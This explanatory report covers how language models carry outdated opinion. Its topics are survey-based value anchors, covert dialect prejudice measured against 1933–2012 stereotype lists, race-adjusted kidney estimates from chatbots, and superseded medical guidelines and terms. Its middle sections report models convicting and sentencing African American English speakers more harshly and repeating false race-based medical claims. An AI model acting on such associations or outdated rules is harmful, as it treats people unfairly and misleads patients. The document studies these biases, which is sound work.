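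The size of this effect can be estimated with the invented country. Suppose a model has up-to-date knowledge, and its points scatter randomly in all directions around the true position in 2019, with an average error of 0.18, about the same as Claude's. The survey of 2019 would then be nearest 64% of the time, that of 2012 22% of the time and that of 2005 14% of the time. The average lag would be

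0.22 × 7 + 0.14 × 14 = 3.5 years

In the invented country, random errors averaging 0.24, like Qwen's, would produce an apparent lag of 4.3 years. Qwen's measured lag of 4.7 years is close to what random error alone could produce, while Claude's lag of 7.0 years is twice what errors of its size would produce. These comparisons depend on how fast the invented country changes, because the same error produces a shorter apparent lag in a country that changes quickly. A proper control would shift the real survey positions by random errors and search for the nearest wave again. The researchers have published the coordinates needed for this.

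As another baseline, picking waves at random would select the latest wave for about 30% of the 36 countries and produce an average lag of 1.2 waves. All four models did better, but Claude's 36% is close to the random baseline. Saha and colleagues' results for single questions are also close to chance, so the nearest year on one question is weak evidence about a model. With two surveys to choose from, the newest was the best match for Llama-3.3-70B in 54.6% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With three or more, the newest was the best match in 36.3% of cases, compared with 30.9% by chance.

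Countries where opinion shifted and then returned to where it started can also distort the average lag. Their oldest survey may resemble their latest, so a tiny difference can decide which one is nearest to a model's point. India's surveys date from 2001, 2006, 2012 and 2023. If a model's point for India fell nearest to 2001, India alone would add 0.6 years to the average lag of all 36 countries.

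A model that understates the differences between countries can also appear to lag behind the present. Claude's placements of countries on the secular axis had only 65% of their real spread. This pulls secular countries toward the middle, so a secular country that has become more secular will look as it did in an earlier year. This might explain some of Claude's old anchors, although the researchers did not test it.

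### Ahead of the surveys

Nearly all the countries in the study moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model that simply lagged behind public opinion should place them too low on both axes. Only Gemini and Claude come near this pattern. Gemini's offset was −0.047 on the secular axis and zero on self-expression. Claude was too low on the secular axis by about the same amount, but too high on self-expression. GPT-5.5 was also too low on the secular axis and too high on self-expression, and its self-expression error was nearly twice as large as its secular one.

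Qwen was too high on both. On average, its descriptions went beyond the latest surveys in the direction most countries were moving, yet its average anchor was 4.7 years in the past. Such an anchor therefore doesn't show that the model's picture is out of date.

A model that is ahead on the map could be ahead in time, or it could be making every country resemble the United States or Western Europe a little too much, which would also raise its self-expression score. The map can't separate the two explanations, because many countries have also moved toward self-expression over time.

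The latest survey for most of the 40 countries is also old, dating from 2017 to 2020. Where it dates from 2018, a model anchored seven years earlier matches opinion in 2011, 15 years before the test. But a model that seems ahead of the 2018 survey might be describing 2026 correctly. A country that kept moving at 0.13 units per decade would have moved about 0.10 units since 2018, which is close to the size of Qwen's offset.

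The eighth wave of the World Values Survey could settle this. It had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, but once it is released, researchers can compare it with the answers these models have already given. Answers that looked like errors because they fell beyond the seventh wave might turn out to be close to the eighth, and some of the apparent lags in other countries might grow.

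Even a confirmed lag would not show whether the models' values are still changing with opinion or have stopped, because the four models in the anchor study are all about the same age. Saha, Khurana and their co-authors tested two generations of models from one company. The newest survey best matched 47.3% of the undated answers from GPT-4o (2024) and 45.9% of those from GPT-5.4 (2026), so the newer model was no closer to recent opinion by this measure. But most of the surveys ended before either model's training text did, so this comparison had little chance of detecting a difference.

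### How well survey answers can date a model

A point on the map averages many answers, so it can also be accurate because errors in those answers cancel out. In the supplementary data of Daryani and colleagues, the models' average estimate for the rating of abortion was 4.14 out of 10, compared with 3.23 among all survey respondents, which makes the models' countries look more secular by 0.32 standard scores. Their average estimate for the share of people who consider independence an important quality in a child was 35%, compared with 50% in the surveys, which makes the countries look more traditional by 0.30 and almost cancels the first error. The comparison is rough, because pooling respondents gives more weight to countries with larger samples, but it shows that a model with an anchor of 2012 doesn't necessarily report 2012 views on abortion.

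A model can match the survey's percentages on single questions and still get wrong which opinions go together. In a real population, for instance, people who value obedience may also tend to be religious. A model could match a given year's percentages on both questions but miss that link, and so describe a population that never existed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making a small model answer 193 questions from wave 7 like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. Versions trained on forum posts by members of each group came closer to the real percentages than versions that were only given a description of the group in the prompt. But the trained versions were slightly worse at reproducing which opinions go together, and neither method did this well.

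Small changes in method can shift a model's estimates more than decades of social change shifted real opinion. When Saha and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama-3.3-70B in two ways on 300 pairs of surveys, its estimates shifted by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. In more than half of their benchmark, real opinion had shifted by between 0.03 and 0.10 from the older survey to the newer one. The overall pattern of flattening remained after the rewording, so it is fairly solid, but the nearest year for a particular question and country is much less reliable.

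Daryani and colleagues did not vary their wording. They cite Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who found correlations above 0.96 between results from different prompts. But those prompts differed only in their examples and the order of the answers, not in the wording of the questions. The correlations also compare the models' alignment scores across countries, so they can stay high even if a new prompt shifts every score by the same amount.

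The problem is greater when a model answers for itself. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from wave 7 without asking them to estimate anyone's opinion, and measured the average squared difference between their answers and those of real populations. The United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral explained its reasoning first and chose its words with some randomness, it differed from the United States by 0.022. When it still explained its reasoning but always chose the most probable word, the difference was 0.188. Changing how the model chooses words can therefore make it go from looking like a Western country to differing from the United States more than Germany differs from Iran.

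The implicit anchors come from prompting the model to "estimate the distribution of answers" across a population, not from such self-reported answers. An old anchor for Canada therefore shows at most that the model has an outdated picture of Canadians.

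## Racial stereotypes from 1933 and from 2012 in the same models

Psychologists asked Americans for their stereotypes of Black people in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, using much the same list of adjectives each time. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared these answers with the racial associations of language models. The models' associations were closest to the 1933 answers when a prompt contained African American English, and closest overall to the 2012 answers when it named a race.

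### Four surveys and one list

Psychologists call the first three studies the Princeton Trilogy, after the university whose students took part. Participants received 84 adjectives and picked the five that best described a group such as African Americans. *Stereotyping by Omission*, by Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, reported the 2012 follow-up. The stereotypes became more favorable over the decades. "Lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid" were among the adjectives picked most often in 1933, and by 2012 all three had dropped out of the top five.

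Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into unfinished sentences such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and measured the probability of every adjective as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. For each adjective, they calculated

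association = average over all pairs of ln [p(adjective | dialect version) / p(adjective | standard version)]

In an invented example, "lazy" has a probability of 0.6% after one dialect tweet and 0.4% after its translation, so that pair contributes ln 1.5, or 0.41, to the average. A positive average means that the model links the adjective more with the dialect. The researchers also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, with broadly similar results. To measure *overt* stereotypes, they replaced the tweets with the words "black" and "white". They call associations triggered by the dialect alone *covert*.

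The researchers could use only 37 of the 84 adjectives, because each had to be a single unit in every model's vocabulary. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the study's preprint, compares a model's ranking with a human one using a score that is high when the adjectives people chose most often are near the top of the model's ranking. For example, the two leading adjectives of 1933 were "lazy" and "ignorant". If a model ranks them first and fourth, they make up 1/1 of its ranking down to "lazy" and 2/4 down to "ignorant", for an average of 0.75. The researchers averaged this score over the top one, two, three, four and five human adjectives. A perfect match gives 1, and a random ranking gives about 0.16.

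### Two sets of associations

The twelve models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table averages the scores of all but GPT-4, because its developer did not give access to enough probabilities.

| Study | Leading adjectives, most frequent first | Covert agreement | Overt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | 0.37 | 0.14 |
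| 1951 | musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 1969 | musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The adjectives that each model associated most strongly show the contrast more directly.

| Model | When the text is in dialect | When the prompt names race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
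| RoBERTa | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic |
| T5 | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

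This is the clearest evidence that one model can blend different decades, because changing the prompt moves the closest match by almost eighty years while the parameters and the list of adjectives stay the same. The evidence of blending in Talkie comes from scattered answers about presidents and dates.

The match with 2012 is much less certain than the contrast between the two conditions. The match depends on RoBERTa, whose overt agreement with the 2012 list was 0.41. The other three models' agreement averaged about 0.20 with each of the 1951, 1969 and 2012 lists, which is close to chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced overt adjectives more flattering than those in any of the human studies, so their descriptions of a named group don't closely match the 2012 list either.

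### What human feedback changed

Of the twelve models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human ratings of their answers. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training. They averaged people's favorability ratings of each model's top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named race, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, with "brilliant" and "imaginative" replacing "aggressive" and "lazy". When the prompt contained dialect, the averages were −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference easily explained by chance.

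A likely reason is that raters can easily recognize an insult to a named group but cannot see a slightly higher probability of "lazy" after a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues similarly argue that developers filter open racism out of the training corpus and discourage it afterward, but at the time had no comparable measures against covert prejudice.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a cleaner comparison, using two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining. When the models were asked directly whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, the base model showed bias in 49.6% of cases and the post-trained version in 8.1%. But when they had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the base model showed bias in 64.1% of cases and the post-trained version in 91.4%, where 50% would be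 neutral.

That increase may have little to do with race. The post-trained model scored 93.6%, close to the original 91.4%, when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colors, and only 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model treats "black" as a color, so its safeguards against racism don't activate. Some of the original score may reflect the symbolism of black and white. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal representation of the two words with one from a text about race lowered the score from 97.3% to 71.2%. A bias remained, so color symbolism is probably not the whole explanation.

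### Simulated jobs and trials

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether dialect affects decisions. The models associated African American English most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across occupations, the strength of the association explained 19% of the variation in prestige. GPT-3.5 was the only model in which the link between association and prestige was too weak to distinguish from chance, partly because it associated the dialect with music and entertainment.

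In two simulated trials, the only evidence was a tweet unrelated to any crime. When the charge was unspecified, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of the first group and 35.3% of the second, and sentenced 10.5% and 6.2% to death. Dialect made no difference to T5's choice between death and life imprisonment. The results show that the associations can influence a decision even when no one mentions race, although choosing between two words after an unrelated tweet is far from a real trial.

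### How much of the match is hostility

The 1933 list is the most negative of the four, so any ranking that puts negative adjectives first will tend to resemble it. The models' covert adjectives were even more negative than that list. Negative adjectives clustered at the top of the models' rankings but were spread throughout the ranking from the 2012 human answers.

The scoring formula shows how much hostility alone would contribute. Ten of the 37 adjectives are clearly negative: aggressive, cruel, dirty, ignorant, lazy, loud, rude, stubborn, stupid and suspicious. A hypothetical model that ranked these ten first in random order, followed by the other 27 in random order, would have an expected agreement of 0.32 with 1933, 0.23 with 1951, 0.19 with 1969 and 0.22 with 2012. It would match 1933 best even though its ranking used no information about any decade. The real models scored 0.37 for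 1933, so hostility alone could explain roughly 70% of their agreement above chance.

The real models exceeded the imaginary one by about 0.06 for each of the three older studies and fell slightly below it for 2012, so the remainder isn't specific to 1933. The choice between 1933 and 1951 is especially fragile because the two lists contain the same five adjectives and differ only in that "musical" moved from third place to first.

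Comparing only negative adjectives removes much of the effect of hostility. The top five adjectives for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 each include all three negative adjectives from the 1933 list (lazy, ignorant and stupid) and neither of the two from 2012 (loud and aggressive). If the ten negative adjectives were in random order, this would happen for a given model about once in 25 times. The three models were trained on similar web text, so their results aren't independent, but they do seem to carry the older stereotypes in particular.

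The evidence is weaker for the two models trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5's top five adjectives include one negative adjective from each list. GPT-4's include both negative adjectives from the 2012 list and only one, "ignorant", from the 1933 list. GPT-4's covert associations are clearly hostile, but its top adjectives are not good evidence that those associations date from 1933.

### Old text or present-day prejudice

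Even a reliable match with an old list would not show that the association came from old text. Bergsieker and colleagues found that people leave out negative content when they describe their stereotypes of groups, so the 2012 list may understate how negative people's views were. The dialect test avoids this omission, which means the comparison is between a model's hidden associations and people's public answers. If many Americans in 2012 still privately held stereotypes from 1933, a model trained only on text from 2012 could have learned them.

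Hofmann and colleagues attribute the contrast to present-day American society, where most white people report positive attitudes in surveys while prejudice continues in less visible forms. They cite "Mock Ebonics", in which people parody the dialect, as an example of the prejudice in web text. On this account, the overt associations, which reflect what people state, and the covert ones, which reflect what they avoid stating, would both come from the present. The model's behavior would still be a blend, but not necessarily of old and new text.

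The list of adjectives also dates from the 1933 study, so it has no words for stereotypes that arose later, and researchers can't use it to find those stereotypes in a model. Gallagher (2021) updated the list for groups in American society today, and researchers could give the newer version to models.

A useful experiment would give the original test to people today. They would read the same tweets, each person seeing only one version of each, and choose five adjectives for the writer without any mention of race. If their choices resembled the 1933 list as closely as the models' rankings do, present-day prejudice would be enough to explain the models' resemblance to it. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by King and colleagues in which a Black speaker giving an alibi seemed more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when using the dialect. People evidently still make such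 judgments, but that experiment didn't produce a ranking to compare with the four lists.

A second experiment would vary the training text. Researchers would train two models of the same design and size, one only on text written since 2000 and the other on a mixture that includes much older text. They would then compare adjectives that are equally negative but typical of different periods, so that general hostility cancels out. Old text would be the cause if only the second model preferred the older stereotypes, but if both did, recent text would be enough to produce the preference. Reposted old documents would be hard to keep out of the first corpus.

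### Newer models

The most recent of the original twelve models was GPT-4, which Hofmann and colleagues tested in its June 2023 version. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models, but none ranked the Princeton adjectives against the four lists. They can therefore show whether the prejudice persists, but not which year's stereotypes it most closely matches.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest test, of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies that differed only in the person's first name. In the other, they judged 35 pairs of texts, each pair with the same content in the two varieties of English.

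All 19 models were more likely to call people with Black names hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. But when the text was in African American English, all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for name bias in hiring, which outsiders can easily check, without correcting for dialect bias. Even with names, 18 of the 19 models still rated Black people as less self-disciplined.

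The largest gaps were in whether a text sounded professional (77 points) and whether its writer seemed educated (69 points). These gaps are weaker evidence of a racial stereotype, because a model may have learned that employers expect standard English. The gaps for intelligence (18 points) and self-discipline (15 points) are smaller but harder to explain that way, since the texts had identical content.

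In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs from the original study from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, laziness and rudeness. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. When they rated each tweet alone, all three favored standard English, but often only slightly. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek's were 52% larger on average. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for this kind of side-by-side comparison.

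Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side comparisons, this increased the bias of DeepSeek and the OpenAI model, which the researchers describe as contrary to the 2024 result. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no text, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed the tweet. Both results can be true if developers have trained models to speak well of Black people but not of their dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding that models associated German dialect speakers with negative traits more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples.

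*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller replication, with 15 sentence pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose three of six adjectives for each writer. It chose "lazy" for 10 of the 15 writers in dialect and 3 in standard English, and "stupid" for 6 and 1 respectively. Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini called nearly everyone intelligent, but still chose "lazy" 8 times for dialect and 3 times for standard English. The only negative options were "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid", so the models could not choose the 2012 stereotypes "loud" or "aggressive".

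The contrast between covert and overt stereotypes can also appear within a single text. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined texts that models wrote in the dialect. These texts tended to contain stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but expressed them in an extremely positive tone.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties of English and tested ten models with downloadable weights on 260 sentences, using prompts about people as tenants, neighbors and roommates. Compared with standard American English, African American English made negative adjectives more probable, while Nigerian Standard English made them less probable. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change such as whether a person likes red or blue.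 In the roommate prompts, African American English raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean", which is hard to interpret as a stereotype.

The specific adjectives are better evidence of which period the stereotypes come from. For tenants who used African American English, the probabilities of "unstable", "shady" and "irresponsible" rose most. "Lazy", the leading adjective of 1933, was not among them, although it became 67% more probable for tenants who used Nigerian Pidgin. Pidgin also made "corrupt" 68% more probable for tenants and more than doubled the probability of "foreign" for neighbors. Abdullah and Orji connect this pattern with present-day stereotypes of Nigerians as fraudsters and outsiders. Those stereotypes are unlikely to come from American text of the 1930s, so models can probably learn hostile stereotypes about a dialect's speakers from recent text alone.

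## Replaced medical rules and terms that models still use

It is easier to tell when a medical rule went out of date than when a stereotype did, because a professional body usually announces the rule's replacement. If the announcement comes well before a model's knowledge cutoff, the training corpus contains both versions, and researchers can check which one the model follows. In a well-documented case from September 2021, American specialists abandoned an adjustment for race in a common kidney test.

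### The race factor in kidney tests

Doctors describe how well the kidneys clean the blood by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). It averages about 116 milliliters per minute in people in their twenties and falls with age. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. For a woman with a creatinine level above 0.7 milligrams per deciliter, the standard equation from 2009 was

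estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 × 1.159 (if she is Black)

The last factor raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%. The 2021 replacement has slightly different numbers and no race factor. The table shows the results of both equations for a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 2.8.

| Equation | Estimate if she is Black | Estimate if she is not |
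|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21 | 18 |
| 2021, without race | 19 | 19 |

American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. Under the 2009 equation, this woman would qualify if she were white but not if she were Black. Cynthia Delgado, who co-chaired the task force that reviewed the equation, raised the same problem about transplant referrals in Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; 'more work ahead'* (2021).

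The factor existed because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine levels in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. Critics objected that race is a social category that groups very different people together, and that a higher estimate can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. The task force compared 26 approaches before recommending the new equation, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that one in three Black patients at the hospital group Mass General Brigham moved to a different category after the group removed race from the calculation.

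The new equation replaced one set of errors with another. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), shows that the old equation typically overestimated GFR by 3.7 for Black patients and 0.5 for others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for others, so the gap between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.6. Using a second blood marker, cystatin C, along with creatinine reduces the gap to 3.0, and both the task force and the institute recommend it. Choosing an equation therefore raises partly moral questions about which errors are worse and whether a patient's race should count at all. A model that still applies the race factor follows an older answer to those questions.

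### Race-based answers from chatbots

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) reports how ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude answered nine questions, each asked five times. When asked how to calculate estimated GFR, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, and sometimes defended this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. In one answer, GPT-4 also wrote that normal lung function is 10–15% lower in Black people than in white people. All four chatbots repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness, but rejected the idea that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human raters may have corrected the models on notorious subjects such as race and genetics.

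For the two OpenAI models, this is weak evidence that an old rule can prevail over a new one. OpenAI gave their knowledge cutoff as September 2021, the month the task force recommended the new equation. Their training data could include years of criticism of the race factor but hardly anything about the new equation.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the adjustment. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR. They fitted an equation of the same form as the one above to each model's answers. The fitted race factor was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a white patient's estimate were 50, an otherwise identical Black patient's would be about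 58 from GPT-4, 61 from Claude and 50 from Gemini.

Claude's result is the most informative because Anthropic says the model's training text ends in April 2024, two and a half years after the change. Claude's race factor is larger than the 1.159 in the 2009 equation, which Han and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of stronger racial bias. The model could also be partly reproducing an older equation, from around 2000, that raised estimates for Black patients by 21%. Gemini's result shows that a model can learn about kidney function without applying a noticeable race factor.

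These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test for models from 2025 or 2026. For *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, researchers gave the nine questions to two medical models from Google. The newer one, Med-PaLM 2, answered the questions on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race without inappropriate race-based content, but a closer reading of all the answers still found some of the earlier problems. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 36,000 patient descriptions and found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, frequently reproduced racial stereotypes about common diseases. This fault is related, but a model could have it and still use the new kidney equation. Han and colleagues have published their code, so repeating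 their test on current models would take little work.

### Superseded guidelines in newer models

Broader tests of replaced medical advice do include recent models. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes research reviews, had changed its verdict. Eight models were asked whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases.

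A random choice among the three answers would give the outdated one 33% of the time, so that figure is not as high as it sounds. The most common change was from insufficient evidence to a clear verdict, so a model that is merely cautious can look outdated. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the old verdicts and 31% of the latest ones.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a better design for this purpose in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Each of their 721 questions offered a current recommendation, the one it had replaced, two plausible but false ones, and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current recommendation in 70.7% of cases, the replaced one in 15.1% and a false one in 2.9%. It therefore chose the replaced recommendation about five times as often as the two false ones combined, which is hard to explain by a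 lack of knowledge alone.

Models can also have trouble applying a new guideline when they are given evidence from it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%.

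Reliance on the old rule probably doesn't explain most of this shortfall. Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that 41.5% of its answers didn't fully incorporate the revised evidence, often because they left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. Only 5.9% of answers kept outdated content, and telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered this to 4.3%. The model kept outdated content more often when a revision changed the strength or certainty of existing advice (10.7%) than when it added new advice (3.0%).

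### Competition between the old version and the new

Older rules have had more time to be written about. The 2009 kidney equation was standard for twelve years, while a corpus that ends in April 2024 has less than three years of text about its successor. Vladika and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 for the titles of Cochrane reviews and found that the earliest reviews were mentioned most. But an updated review usually keeps its title, so the count doesn't show which version a text mentions.

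Consistent with this explanation, Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, instead of dropping suddenly at the knowledge cutoff. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text.

They also found that when a question named the year of the older guideline and asked what it had recommended, accuracy was only 25% to 54% as high as for current guidelines. This is evidence against the explanation that old text simply dominates, because the models should then have found these questions easier. The current option may also have been easy to guess from its wording, since a model with just 3 billion parameters chose it 54% of the time. A model that favored the better-sounding option would do well on questions about current guidelines and badly on those about old ones.

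Corrections also keep an old rule in circulation, because they usually repeat it. The kidney institute writes that race-based equations are "no longer recommended", but on the same page it describes them, compares their accuracy with the new equations' and advises clinicians that they may still need the older results for comparison. Suppose that 6,000 pages in a corpus use the race factor and 4,000 recommend the new equation. If half of the 4,000 also print the old factor, it appears on 8,000 pages, although only 6,000 endorse it.

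The 2,000 pages that print both include a warning with the old factor. A prompt that resembles those pages should make the warning more likely, while one that resembles a hospital handout from 2012 may produce the factor without the warning. The result would be a blend, as in the dialect tests.

In 2023, all four chatbots gave race-based answers about lungs when the question concerned a Black woman or a Black man, but none did when the question left out race. Their answers about kidneys mentioned race either way. This is probably because nearly every full account of the old kidney equation listed race as an input, while general descriptions of lung capacity seldom mentioned it.

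A model that can search for documents may still confuse old and current guidelines, because the search can return both. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. In one case, the model found the correct guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. The researchers attribute this error to conflicts between the sources.

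### Superseded words for groups of people

Some terms for groups of people also have official replacement dates. A 2010 US law replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in federal health and education law, and a 2016 law removed "Negro" and "Oriental" from two older statutes. "Transgender" has replaced "transsexual" more gradually, with no single date for the change.

*Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) states that the training data of language models lean toward historical and mainstream usage. Research on bias can add older terms to later training data, much as corrections of the kidney equation do. *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), a test of whether models amplify stigma, has a category called "Mental Retardation", thirteen years after federal law replaced the term. The identity terms in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024)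 include "transsexual men", "midgets" and "deaf mute people".

In these tests, however, the researchers supplied the words, so the results can't show how often a model would choose them. A proper measurement would separate the terms a model uses by default from those it repeats after a user. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model writes "intellectual disability" in 99 of 100 answers to a neutral question, but repeats "mental retardation" in 60 of 100 answers when the user writes it first. The model would use the current term by default, but many users of the older term would never see the newer one. Researchers could also check whether the older term changes the model's advice by asking the same question about schooling or marriage with each term. If the answers were more restrictive with the older term, that would suggest the model also repeats attitudes from the period when the term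 was standard.

### When an older term is appropriate

Counting superseded words requires a list of them, which is hard to draw up. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) describes a set of terms for testing models, some of them labeled "dispreferred". These include "handicapped" and "wheelchair-bound" but also newer expressions such as "differently abled" and "neurodivergent", so a model that uses dispreferred terms is not necessarily using old ones. The list also prefers "autistic" to "with autism", yet "with dyslexia" to "dyslexic".

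The people concerned also disagree about whether to say "autistic person" or "person with autism". Putting the person first is meant to stress that a disability is only one part of someone's life. Others put the disability first because they regard it as an identity and a community, as many Deaf people do. *Intersectional Inquiry* recommends following each individual's choice, which a model can do only if the person's preference is available to it. Similarly, some people still call themselves transsexual, and a model that corrected them would be imposing a general rule on how they describe themselves.

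A list of approved terms also goes out of date. *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems* discusses the "euphemism treadmill", in which a neutral replacement gradually takes on the contempt attached to the word it replaced. "Mental retardation" was once a neutral replacement for words such as "feeble-minded". The article argues that better terms are still worthwhile as one part of a broader reform, because language affects how people feel about a problem and respond to it.

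Historical and technical material needs its original wording. A model would be wrong to replace "Colored" in the name of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, or to modernize a quotation from a 1927 court decision. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's disease classification has a code named "transsexualism", so a model asked what that code means has to use the word.

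Official usage also differs between countries. British health services usually use "learning disability" for what Americans call intellectual disability, while in the United States the term refers to conditions such as dyslexia. The kidney equation differs too. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients. The woman in the earlier example would get an estimate of 18 under that policy, whatever her race, and 19 under the American one. A test for outdated medical advice therefore has to look for the race factor, because an answer that uses the 2009 equation without it may be correct in Europe.

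## Moral opinion that shifts after the training data ends

When opinion changes after a model's cutoff, the training data contains only the earlier opinion, so no prompt can bring out the later one, unlike in the case of the replaced medical rules. A yearly American poll on a moral question shows how large the resulting error can be, especially when a long trend reverses.

### Gay and lesbian relations in Gallup's polls

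Every May since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether they believe gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable or morally wrong. The table shows twelve of those years, and Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) gives the full series.

| | 2001 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable (%) | 40 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 67 | 63 | 66 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
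| Morally wrong (%) | 53 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The early polls asked about "homosexual behavior" and later "homosexual relations", which may have affected the first figures a little.

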